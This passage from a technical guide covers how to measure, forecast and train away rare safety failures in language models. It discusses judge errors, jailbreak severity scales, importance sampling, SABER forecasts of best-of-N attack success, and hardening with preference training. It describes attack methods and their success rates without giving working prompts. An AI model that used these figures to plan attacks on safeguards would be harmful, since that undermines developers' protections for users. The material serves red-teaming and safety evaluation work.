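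The corrected rate of 62% assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If a model keeps giving the same harmless answer and the judge wrongly flags it every time, twelve flags are no better evidence than one. In the worst case, all the flags on a prompt are right or wrong together. At a precision of 54%, Llama 3.1 8B's rate with 50 answers would then fall from 65% to 35%. That would still be well above the 19% for one answer, so sampling probably does find more real failures, but 62% could be much too high.

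Testers could settle the question by having people label every flagged answer for a random set of prompts from each method. They could then count how often all of a prompt's flags are wrong and compare the result with the formula. Until someone does this, a prompt should count as a confirmed failure only after a person has read at least one answer to it and judged that answer unsafe.

### What a second judge can do

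Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a second judge removes fewer false flags than it would if their errors were independent. In the earlier example with 59 flags, a second judge with the same error rates and independent errors would keep eight of the nine real failures and have about a one in 200 chance of wrongly confirming each of the 50 false flags. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of answers overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the answers that every other judge had got wrong. If errors were independent, their accuracy would have been about the same on both. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

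A second judge that differs more from the first should help more. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of over 1,010 expert-written harmful prompts, uses a panel of language-model judges with a separate grading guide for each prompt. A guide can list what a dangerous answer would have to contain, and checking for those items is easier than judging whether a response seems harmful. For an innocent question about a drug, the guide can give the correct dose. An auditor could write such guides while choosing the prompts, before seeing any answers.

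Even then, people should use the second judge to decide which flagged answers to read first, without ruling out the ones it rejects. If it rejects 40 of the 59 flags, a person should still read some of those 40. Otherwise nobody will notice if both judges miss or misread the same kind of answer.

Choosing only requests that judges find easy to grade is less useful for an audit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides a subset of 41 requests on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%. It selected those requests by judge accuracy in the same data, so accuracy on new answers will probably be lower. A developer also can't leave out a dangerous type of request just because it's hard to grade.

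### What people should read

Human readers should work blind, without knowing whether a judge flagged an answer or which model and search method produced it. Otherwise they may tend to agree with the flag. The simplest way to blind them is to shuffle flagged and unflagged answers together. At least two people should label each answer that could count as a failure, and a subject expert should decide disagreements. Human errors matter too when most flags are false. A reader who wrongly confirmed 5% of the 50 false flags would add two or three failures to the nine real ones.

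Reading a random sample of the unflagged answers is a weak test of whether the judge is missing failures. Suppose people read 300 of the 9,941 unflagged answers and find nothing unsafe. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged answers could still be unsafe, which is about 100 missed failures, while the judge has found only nine. A random sample can reveal that the judge misses a whole category of common harm, but it can't measure what share of rare failures the judge catches.

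Readers can strengthen the check by reading extra answers that scored just below the judge's threshold, where missed failures are more likely. They can also measure the judge's sensitivity directly by giving it answers that experts already know are unsafe, perhaps from earlier audits of the same model. If the judge catches 90 of 100, its sensitivity to answers of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%.

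For each prompt with flags, the readers should read several flagged answers in random order. At a precision of 22%, they will read about four or five on average to find a real failure, assuming that errors are independent. They can stop there if they only need to know whether the prompt can fail. But stopping at the first real failure distorts the measured precision, so to estimate precision they should label every answer in a separate random sample of flags.

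### Correcting the failure rate

Once the readers have measured precision and sensitivity, the average failure rate is

share of answers flagged × precision / sensitivity

In the example, the judge flags 0.59% of answers. Multiplying by 15% and dividing by 0.9 gives about 0.1%, the true rate.

For rare failures, reading the flagged outputs works better than subtracting the false flags expected from the judge's published false positive rate, because a small error in that rate can badly distort the result. In the example, the judge's real false positive rate is 0.5%. If the published rate is 0.4%, the estimated failure rate doubles to about 0.2%. If the published rate is 0.6%, the auditor subtracts about 60 expected false flags from the judge's 59 flags and gets a negative failure rate.

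A judge's precision doesn't carry over from one setting to another. In the table of failure rates above, precision would fall from 65% to 15% if further training made failures ten times rarer, even with the same judge. Auditors should therefore measure precision again for each model, search method and type of harm, and publish the judge's raw figures next to the corrected ones.

For ASR@N, the safest figure is the share of prompts with at least one failure that people have confirmed. This figure may be a little too low if people checked only some of the flagged outputs. The estimate from 1 − (1 − precision)^k can go beside it, with a note that the estimate assumes independent errors.

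### Grouping duplicates

A model that fails on a prompt often fails in the same way many times. Nine confirmed failures might be one set of instructions worded seven ways and two unrelated answers. Grouping similar outputs makes reading faster and shows the developer that there are three problems to fix rather than nine. It also exposes repeated judge errors. If 30 of the 50 falsely flagged outputs quote the request before refusing, the judge made the same mistake on all 30.

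Software can remove exact copies and then cluster answers with similar embeddings. A person should then read at least two answers from each large cluster, since answers that differ only in a drug's dose can end up together. Each cluster should cover only one type of harm, because two answers that both begin "Of course" may have little else in common.

The auditor needs to record the size of each group. The seven versions of one failure are seven separate draws from the model, so they all count toward the failure rate. Counting only groups would underestimate how often a user would see the problem. Group sizes also matter for training data, since the developer may want to include fewer copies of a common failure and more of the rare ones.

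### How useful a failure would be to a misuser

An answer can comply with a harmful request and still be useless. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labelers counted code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, as long as the model was clearly trying to help. The paper also cites earlier research which found that many supposed jailbreaks produced invented or impractical instructions, and that some models write answers that only sound harmful.

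Willingness to comply is a reasonable definition of failure when the goal is to harden a model, because a more capable model with the same weakness might get the instructions right. How much the answer would help someone matters more for deciding whether to release a model. Only a person who knows the subject can reliably tell a working answer from a plausible one, so the auditor should record compliance and usefulness as separate scores.

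Developers and outside testers often disagree about how serious a failure is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes how developers respond to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. They listen to its reports, but they dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to fix them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a common scale in November 2026, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers only cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

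| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to guide it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

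Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The framework combines the four scores into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. The framework always compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak can score lower two years later. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until December 21, as Business Standard also reports, and advises against relying on it before then.

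Anthropic published a similar draft in July that is more specific about unreliable answers. It scores the same four qualities under slightly different names and adds the scores to give a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0. The draft lowers the capability gain score when a technique produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the ones that work. But reviewers can raise the final level for a single very serious output, such as a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, even if the technique rarely works.

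Both rules matter for failures that appear once in 10,000 answers. A misuser who can test each answer automatically, as is often possible with code, can discard the other 9,999, but one who can't tell a working answer from a wrong one gains much less. Generating 10,000 answers costs only about $120 at the answer length and token price used earlier, so a failure this rare shouldn't get the lowest score for ease of discovery on cost alone. Searching for a one-in-a-million failure would cost about $12,000.

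Neither scale includes the probability of failure, so an audit should report that probability next to the severity rating. The scales are also poorly suited to rating harm to the user. A chatbot answer that encourages a distressed person to hurt themselves would score zero because it gives an attacker no new capability. For these failures, experts should instead rate how badly following the answer could hurt the user and how likely the user is to recognize that it's wrong.

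## Estimating how often failures will occur in use

Once people have confirmed that a model's failures are real, the developer needs to know how often users will encounter them. The number of failures found in a search doesn't measure this, because methods such as PDPS and LogitTilt are designed to find unusual answers. The developer needs a separate estimate, and must first decide what to estimate.

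### Three quantities

| Quantity | Calculation | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of one prompt, p | The unsafe share of a very large number of answers | How likely the next answer to this prompt is to be unsafe |
| ASR@N over a set of prompts | The average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the prompts | How many of these requests a persistent user could get through in N tries |
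| Expected failures in deployment | The sum of p over all requests that users send | How many unsafe answers the model will give in a day |

A misuser's chance of success over many tries and the expected number of unsafe answers per day can point to different priorities. Suppose prompt A fails once in 10,000 answers and users send it 500,000 times a day, while prompt B fails 20% of the time and users send it ten times a day. With 100 tries, a misuser has about a 1% chance of success with A and is almost certain to succeed with B. But A produces 50 unsafe answers a day on average, and B produces two. A developer worried about determined misusers should fix B first, and one worried about ordinary users should fix A first.

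### Importance sampling for one prompt

Plain sampling measures the failure rate p directly, but getting the standard error down to 10% of p requires about 100 failures, or about a million answers if p is 1 in 10,000.

Importance sampling draws the answers from a less safe variant of the model, where failures are common, and then corrects for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the shipped model gives the answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the variant gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The failure probability is the total probability of all unsafe answers:

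p = Σ P(x) × h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is now an average over answers drawn from the variant. The tester can draw k answers from the variant, give each unsafe one a weight of P(x)/Q(x), add up the weights and divide by k. This estimate is correct on average if the variant can produce every unsafe answer that the shipped model can.

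Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the shipped model and 0.2 in the variant. Of 500 answers from the variant, about 100 will be unsafe. If each is 2,000 times as likely under the variant, each has a weight of 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to get the same standard error.

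Real savings are much smaller because the weights vary. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio for each token, so a 5% difference per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 130 over 100 tokens. In the example, one of the 100 unsafe answers might have a weight of 0.03 and the other 99 a weight of 0.0002 each. The total would still be about 0.05, but a single answer would account for 60% of it. A second run without such an answer would give an estimate of 0.4 in 10,000.

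Angell and colleagues kept the weights from becoming extreme by keeping the variant close to the original model. They either blended the two models' token probabilities or had the variant write only the opening of an answer and the original finish it. Tokens after the switch are sampled with the original model's own probabilities, so only the opening affects the weight. They compared many combinations of settings on a tenth of their prompts and used the most promising one for the rest.

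The researchers' estimates from 1,000 answers per prompt mostly agreed with those from 10,000 answers from plain sampling. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say 500 were enough to estimate failure probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for innocent questions. On 20 leading questions designed to draw out flattery and 20 to draw out invented facts, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

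The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. If failures occur once in 10,000 answers, a run of 10,000 ordinary answers may contain only one, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out prompts for which the ordinary run contained no failures. But a second check supports the estimates. For 100 requests, they sampled 100 ordinary answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimated failure rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests produced an unsafe answer, compared with 61% of the rewrites.

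The factor of 10 to 20 covers only the number of samples. Calculating each answer's probability under both models takes additional computation, and finding a good variant takes extra runs. The tester needs the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use the method on a closed model. The tester also has to calculate the probabilities under the same settings users will get. If the product excludes unlikely tokens, any answer containing an excluded token has P(x) = 0 and should add nothing to the estimate.

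### How a poor variant hides failures

The most dangerous error is to use a variant that fails often but rarely in the way the shipped model usually fails. Suppose the shipped model fails in 10 of every 100,000 answers, giving harmful instructions openly in one and hiding them in a story in the other nine. The variant gives such instructions openly in 20% of its answers but hides them in a story in only 2 of every 100,000.

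In 99% of 500-answer runs, the variant never writes the story, and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. In the other 1%, one story appears with a weight of 4.5, and the estimate is about 0.9%, roughly ninety times the true rate. These errors cancel out on average, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get the low estimate. That estimate will also look precise because the run contains about 100 unsafe answers with similar weights.

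Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the variant has to cover every region where failures occur, but building such a variant generally requires the knowledge that the method is supposed to provide.

Very low estimates need care. For one request to Phi-4, Angell and colleagues estimated the rate of unsafe answers at five in a trillion, which is too low to check by plain sampling. Their estimate for the same request to Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, although one rewrite of the request had an estimate of 14%. A zero means only that no unsafe answer appeared in that run.

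Some checks can catch a poor variant:

- On prompts that fail about once in 100 answers, the tester can compare the estimate with plain sampling.
- A second variant, made in a different way, should give a similar estimate.
- The unsafe answers should include every kind of failure that earlier searches found for the prompt. If PDPS found the story and the variant never wrote it, the estimate is too low.
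- No single answer should supply a large part of the total weight.

Errors by the judge can instead make the estimate too high. In the example, the shipped model gives safe answers almost every time and the variant 80% of the time, so a typical safe answer has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, the mistake adds 1.25/500, or 0.25%, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true failure probability. People should read the flagged answers with the largest weights before anyone uses the result.

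### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model but doesn't require access to the weights. At each token, software blends the two models' scores in a chosen proportion, and the blended model writes answers. The tester measures how often several blends comply with a harmful request, starting from the less safe end, where compliance is common. Once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm has tended to fall in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model. The tester extends that line to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

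For example, suppose a blend with 40% of the original model complies 10% of the time, and one with 60% complies 1% of the time. Each further 20 percentage points should divide the rate by ten, which gives 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, for the original model.

Logit path extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had never complied with in 100 tries. The aim was to distinguish requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never complied with. Logit path extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling in that comparison drew answers only from the less safe model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used to reduce noise.

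The factor of 30 measures how well the method sorts prompts by risk, not how accurate its estimated probabilities are, so it isn't directly comparable with Angell and colleagues' 10 to 20. The straight line is also only a pattern observed in one small model. If the less safe version never writes the harmful story, moving toward that version won't make the story more common, so this method can miss the same failures as importance sampling. The method is probably most useful for choosing which prompts deserve a larger run. It can also be applied to whole conversations, since it needs only a pass or fail for each attempt.

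### Why ASR@N keeps rising

The next problem is predicting ASR@N for more tries than the tester can run. Suppose a tester draws 100 answers to each of 100 requests, and 40 requests produce at least one unsafe answer. The naive method estimates p, the chance of an unsafe answer, as the share of unsafe answers observed for each request, then calculates 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This gives an ASR@1,000 of 40%, the same as ASR@100. The 60 requests with no failures get p = 0, so their estimated chance of failure stays at zero however many tries a user makes. The other 40 have an observed p of at least 1%, which makes a failure in 1,000 tries almost certain. But some of the 60 probably can fail. A request with p = 1 in 500 has an 82% chance of producing no failures in 100 tries, but only a 14% chance of producing none in 1,000. The naive estimate is too low because it leaves these requests out.

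A better estimate has to say how many prompts have a small p. One clue comes from a pattern that Hughes and colleagues observed in 2024 while testing best-of-N, the attack that makes many random changes to a request. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, the results for most models followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

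When ASR@N is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of prompts that haven't failed yet. This share therefore shrinks by the same factor each time N grows tenfold.

The power law comes from the mix of prompts with different values of p. For any single prompt, the chance of surviving N tries is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and so eventually much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential fall for individual prompts, using Hughes and colleagues' data on 159 harmful requests. Across many prompts, the ones that haven't failed after N tries are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the share of prompts in that range shrinks as a power of N, so does the share that survives. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears when the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then.

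Llama 3 8B, the exception in the data, fits this explanation. It failed on every request within the allowed tries, so it had no group of very resistant prompts, and its ASR@N rose faster than a power law.

### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this pattern into a forecasting method, SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. SABER assumes that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α−1), which is the shape that produces a power law. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution gives, for large N,

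1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The tester already has a measured ASR@n from a smaller number of tries, n. Dividing the formula for N by the formula for n removes C and gives the "anchored" version:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Software estimates α and β by finding the values that make the observed counts of unsafe answers most likely. A prompt with no failures is evidence that p is small, but it does not prove that p is zero.

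In the example, ASR@100 is 40%. If α is 0.3, then (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.5, so half of the remaining 60% should fail by 1,000 tries, for a forecast of about 70%. Another tenfold increase would halve the remainder again, giving 85% at 10,000 tries.

A larger α means a faster rise. With α = 0.3, a misuser would need about 400,000 tries per request to reach 95%, but with α = 0.6 only about 6,300. (Feng and colleagues say the reverse in one passage, but their formulas clearly give this result.)

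They tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three automated ways of altering prompts, two target models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They made 10,000 tries per request to establish the true ASR@1,000, then predicted it from 100 tries. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the naive method. These four combinations show where the naive method does badly:

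| Way of altering prompts | Target model | True ASR@1,000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that adds text | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| Random changes to letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random changes to letters | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Rewriting by a reasoning model | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

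The second row shows SABER's largest error, six points. Its estimates were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, so a developer relying on them would underestimate the risk. The Beta distribution also fit only nine of the 12 well. In the other three, too many requests failed almost always or almost never for the distribution to fit.

Feng and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 1,000 tries. Extrapolating from 100 tries to a million is much riskier, partly because the Beta model implies that every prompt will fail eventually. If some prompts truly never fail, ASR@N levels off below 100%, and a tester can't tell from 100 tries whether a prompt has p = 0 or p = 1 in a million. Feng and colleagues suggest modeling prompts that never fail as a separate group, but the tester would still need evidence of how large that group is. Their attacks also altered the prompt on every try, so a developer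 who wants forecasts for repeated, unaltered requests should check the method on those first.

The forecast also needs a range. If α is between 0.2 and 0.4, the example's forecast is between 62% and 76%. Feng and colleagues' formula for this range treats ASR@n as exact, but with 100 requests, a measured 40% could easily be off by nearly ten percentage points.

Adding prompts improves the estimates more than adding tries per prompt. In a simulation with 10,000 tries in total, Feng and colleagues got the steadiest estimates of α from about ten tries on each of 1,000 prompts. In the real tests, using only 40 of the 159 requests raised the average error from 1.7 points to 2.9.

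### Forecasting prompts nobody has tested

SABER covers more tries on the tested prompts, but users will also send new prompts, and a few of these may be much riskier than any the tester saw. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this risk with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

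Their method works in four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the size of the exponent in the worst p by a constant factor. For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth-riskiest has p = 10^−6, which represents the worst of 100 prompts, and the riskiest has p = 10^−4, which represents the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts. Another tenfold increase gives about 10^−1.8,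 or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000, even though no test prompt failed more than once in 10,000 answers.

The forecast is a typical value, not an upper limit. Schwarzer and Niekum note that even with a perfect line, the worst prompt in use will exceed the forecast about 63% of the time.

Jones and colleagues ran their main test on 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each topic, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

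The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3,000 or more. For forecasts of the worst of 10,000 prompts, increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

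To save computation, these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a telltale word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher than in the earlier tests, which makes large errors less likely.

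The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as users' prompts, and that the ten riskiest are far enough into the tail to show its true shape. The second assumption fails when a small, dangerous group of prompts is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method usually overestimates risk but underestimates it in this case. If 15 in 10,000 prompts belong to such a group, a test of 100 prompts has an 86% chance of containing none, while 2,000 prompts in use have a 95% chance of containing at least one. In one illustration, they told a small model to keep a password secret. The forecast chance that the worst prompt would extract it was about 35%, but the true figure was 93%.

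They propose training the model so that its risk scores follow a straighter line. This greatly improved forecasts in small experiments, but making the tail more predictable doesn't necessarily make it safe. They also examined several measures, including toxicity, on a million real conversations. The shape of the tail varied widely between measures and sample sizes, so a line that worked for one kind of harm may not work for another.

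Angell and colleagues tried a more cautious forecast that doesn't extrapolate a trend line. If a share s of test prompts has a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. For example, the chance is 63% when s = 1% and n = 100. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rewrites to a test set and used it to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions were good.

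But these weren't really new requests, because the random split put some of nearly every request's 25 rewrites on each side, with seven or eight in the test set on average. The result shows that a sample of wordings can predict the risk of other wordings of the *same* requests. Testing whether the method works for new requests would require keeping all 25 rewrites of a request on the same side. The method also can't predict a prompt riskier than the worst one in the test.

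An early study, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), estimated how often random inputs would lead small models to produce one particular token under greedy decoding. It compared importance sampling over inputs with extrapolation from the models' internal values. Later work has applied both ideas to whole answers and more realistic prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues the original research and adds a scoring rule for comparing estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion. It also warns that a few extreme internal values can make the estimates too high.

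### From probabilities to failures per day

To estimate failures in deployment, a developer multiplies the number of requests by their average failure probability. It's best to do this separately for each type of request, since the probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude. Here is an invented example for a service with a million requests a day:

| Type of request | Requests per day | Average failure probability | Expected failures per day |
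|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Borderline | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 979,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 |

The total is about four failures a day, or 120 in a 30-day month. Ordinary requests contribute as many failures as plainly harmful ones, even though an ordinary request is 1,000 times less likely to cause one. They also contribute most of the uncertainty. If the developer's only evidence about them is 30,000 safe answers, the upper bound on their failure rate is 1 in 10,000, which would mean 98 failures a day.

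The expected total is correct even if failures tend to happen together, because averages add up whether or not events are independent. The chance of a day without any failures does depend on independence. If failures are independent and average four a day, that chance is about 2%. If they come in bursts with the same average, more days will have few or no failures, and some will have far more than four.

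The averages should come from prompts that resemble real traffic. OpenAI gets these by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. In a study of GPT-5.4, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* looked at categories of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. In eight of 11 such categories, it also estimated the new rate better than reusing the previous model's rate did. Agents that use tools are the hardest case, because their behavior depends on files and services that a replay has to imitate.

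Replay can't measure very rare failures. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, it isn't expected to work for behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with a million messages a day, a failure just below that rate could still occur nearly five times a day. A developer could use importance sampling to estimate p for each of several thousand real prompts and then average the results. This would reveal low probabilities that a single replay would miss. But if most of the risk comes from one prompt in 100,000, a sample of a few thousand will probably not include any such prompt, and the average will be far too low.

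Outside auditors don't have real traffic, but public conversations may be a fair substitute. OpenAI measured rates of misbehavior on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared them with rates in its own products. In 95% of the comparisons, the two rates were within a factor of about 11 of each other. That's too imprecise to distinguish four failures a day from 20, but precise enough to distinguish four from 400. OpenAI ran these tests with its full set of safeguards, so the result doesn't show how well WildChat predicts the behavior of a model alone.

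### When users or prompts change

| Estimate | Still valid after | Needs a new test after |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of one prompt | Any change in who sends it or how often | A change in wording, system prompt, settings or model |
| ASR@N and SABER's α | A change in the number of tries | A change in the set of prompts, the way of altering them, the judge or the model |
| Extreme-value forecast | More prompts of the same kind | New kinds of prompt, or a change in the model |
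| Expected failures per day | A change in the volume of each known type of request | New types of request, a different mix within a type, or a change in the model |

The first estimate doesn't depend on the users, so it stays valid when they change, but it covers only one wording. The last is easy to update if the developer has kept a separate rate for each type of request. If plainly harmful requests in the example rose from 1,000 to 10,000 a day, the developer could calculate without new testing that the expected total would rise from four to 13. This assumes that the new harmful requests are like the old ones.

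The prompts a model receives can change after release, because people who misuse it share wordings that work. Suppose somebody finds a wording that produces an unsafe answer 20% of the time and posts it online, and 5,000 people each try it once the next day. The model would give about 1,000 unsafe answers, even though its failure probability for each prompt has not changed. Developers should recalculate the expected number of unsafe answers from recent traffic after release, and test any wording that suddenly becomes popular.

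## Training the model on the failures found

Once people have confirmed a set of failures, the developer can train the model on them, which is called hardening. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, hardening made attacks succeed much less often. It also helped against attacks that were missing from the training data, though less reliably. But it made some models refuse most harmless requests that looked suspicious. Both the protection and the unnecessary refusals depend heavily on which examples the developer trains on.

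### Turning a failure into a training record

A useful record has five fields. Here is an invented example:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The system prompt, the earlier conversation and a parent's question about a painkiller dose for a small child |
| Unsafe answer | A friendly reply that gives the adult dose |
| Preferred safe answer | The correct dose for the child's weight, with advice to check it with a pharmacist |
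| Harm category | Dangerous medical advice |
| Origin | Model version, plain sampling at temperature 1, 3 failures in 10,000 answers, confirmed by two readers |

The developer can use the origin field to see whether most records came from a method that steers the model, such as LogitTilt, and give more weight to failures that plain sampling also produces. Each record should also identify the group of similar failures its answer belongs to.

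The audit has usually already produced many safe answers that could serve as the preferred answer. If the model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 tries, the other 999 answers are safe and in the model's own style, so training on one of them changes little else about how the model writes. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took this approach in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks, labeled the answers by a majority vote of three judges, and picked a safe answer at random for each prompt on which the model had sometimes failed. Llama 3 8B failed on all 64 tries for only five prompts, so almost every prompt had at least one safe answer.

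Choosing the preferred answer at random can select a curt refusal, and the wording of a refusal matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into the statement that the model won't help and the explanation of why. Training on the explanations alone reduced refusals of harmless requests and rarely made the model less safe. Explanations that mentioned details of the request also affected how well the model could tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones. For questions like the parent's, any refusal is inadequate, so an expert should write or check the preferred answer.

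The finished data set contains the most harmful text the model can write, so the developer should encrypt it, restrict and log access, and keep copies out of shared folders and ordinary logs. For the most dangerous topics, the developer can cut off the harmful answer in each record soon after it begins to comply. This is enough to train against the opening but helps less with answers that turn harmful later. If a script swaps the safe and unsafe fields, the training will teach the model to comply with harmful requests, so an automatic check should confirm before each run that the preferred answers are the safe ones. The developer also has to keep the records out of the general text on which it trains its next model.

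### Four ways to use the records

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the chosen safe answers more likely | Prompts and safe answers |
| Preference training | Makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one | Prompts with both answers |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | Makes answers that a judge marks as unsafe less likely | Prompts and a reliable judge |
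| Correcting the reward model | Changes the scores that guide later reinforcement learning | Prompts with both answers, then another training run |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the safe answer, suits failures that happen often. If the model already opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) for refusing is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001. That leaves almost nothing to correct, so the model mostly learns the wording of the chosen answer. Gupta, Shah and Zhang found that the half of their prompts that failed least often added little, and they trained only on the other half. For Llama 3 8B, that left out nearly every prompt that failed in less than about 9% of answers, the kind that an audit of rare failures is meant to find.

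Preference training uses the unsafe answer as well. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, the loss for each pair is

−ln σ(β × [ln(P(s)/P₀(s)) − ln(P(u)/P₀(u))])

where s is the safe answer, u the unsafe one, P₀ the original model's probability and P the trained model's. β sets how strongly the training responds to changes, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, P equals P₀, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, whether the unsafe answer had a probability of one in ten or one in a billion. Rare failures therefore count as much as common ones. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. It can fall while *both* answers become less likely, as long as the unsafe one falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to other answers that nobody has checked. Developers should track both probabilities during training.

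Reinforcement learning lets the model write new answers and rewards or penalizes them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of eight answers is unsafe and gets a reward of 0 while the others get 1, the unsafe answer's advantage is −2.6 and each safe answer's is about +0.4. If all eight are safe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When a prompt has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no failure. Plain GRPO on such a prompt would waste nearly all of its compute unless the developer adds failures from the audit to the groups.

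Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, ran into this problem while hardening Llama 3.1 8B against prompts from an attacker model. Llama's answers to a prompt were usually all refusals or all compliant. GRPO still raised the refusal rate on attack prompts that had succeeded from 0% to 48%. They then sampled answers from this partly trained model at temperature 1.5 and used the best refusals for supervised fine-tuning. For prompts the model never refused, another model wrote the refusal.

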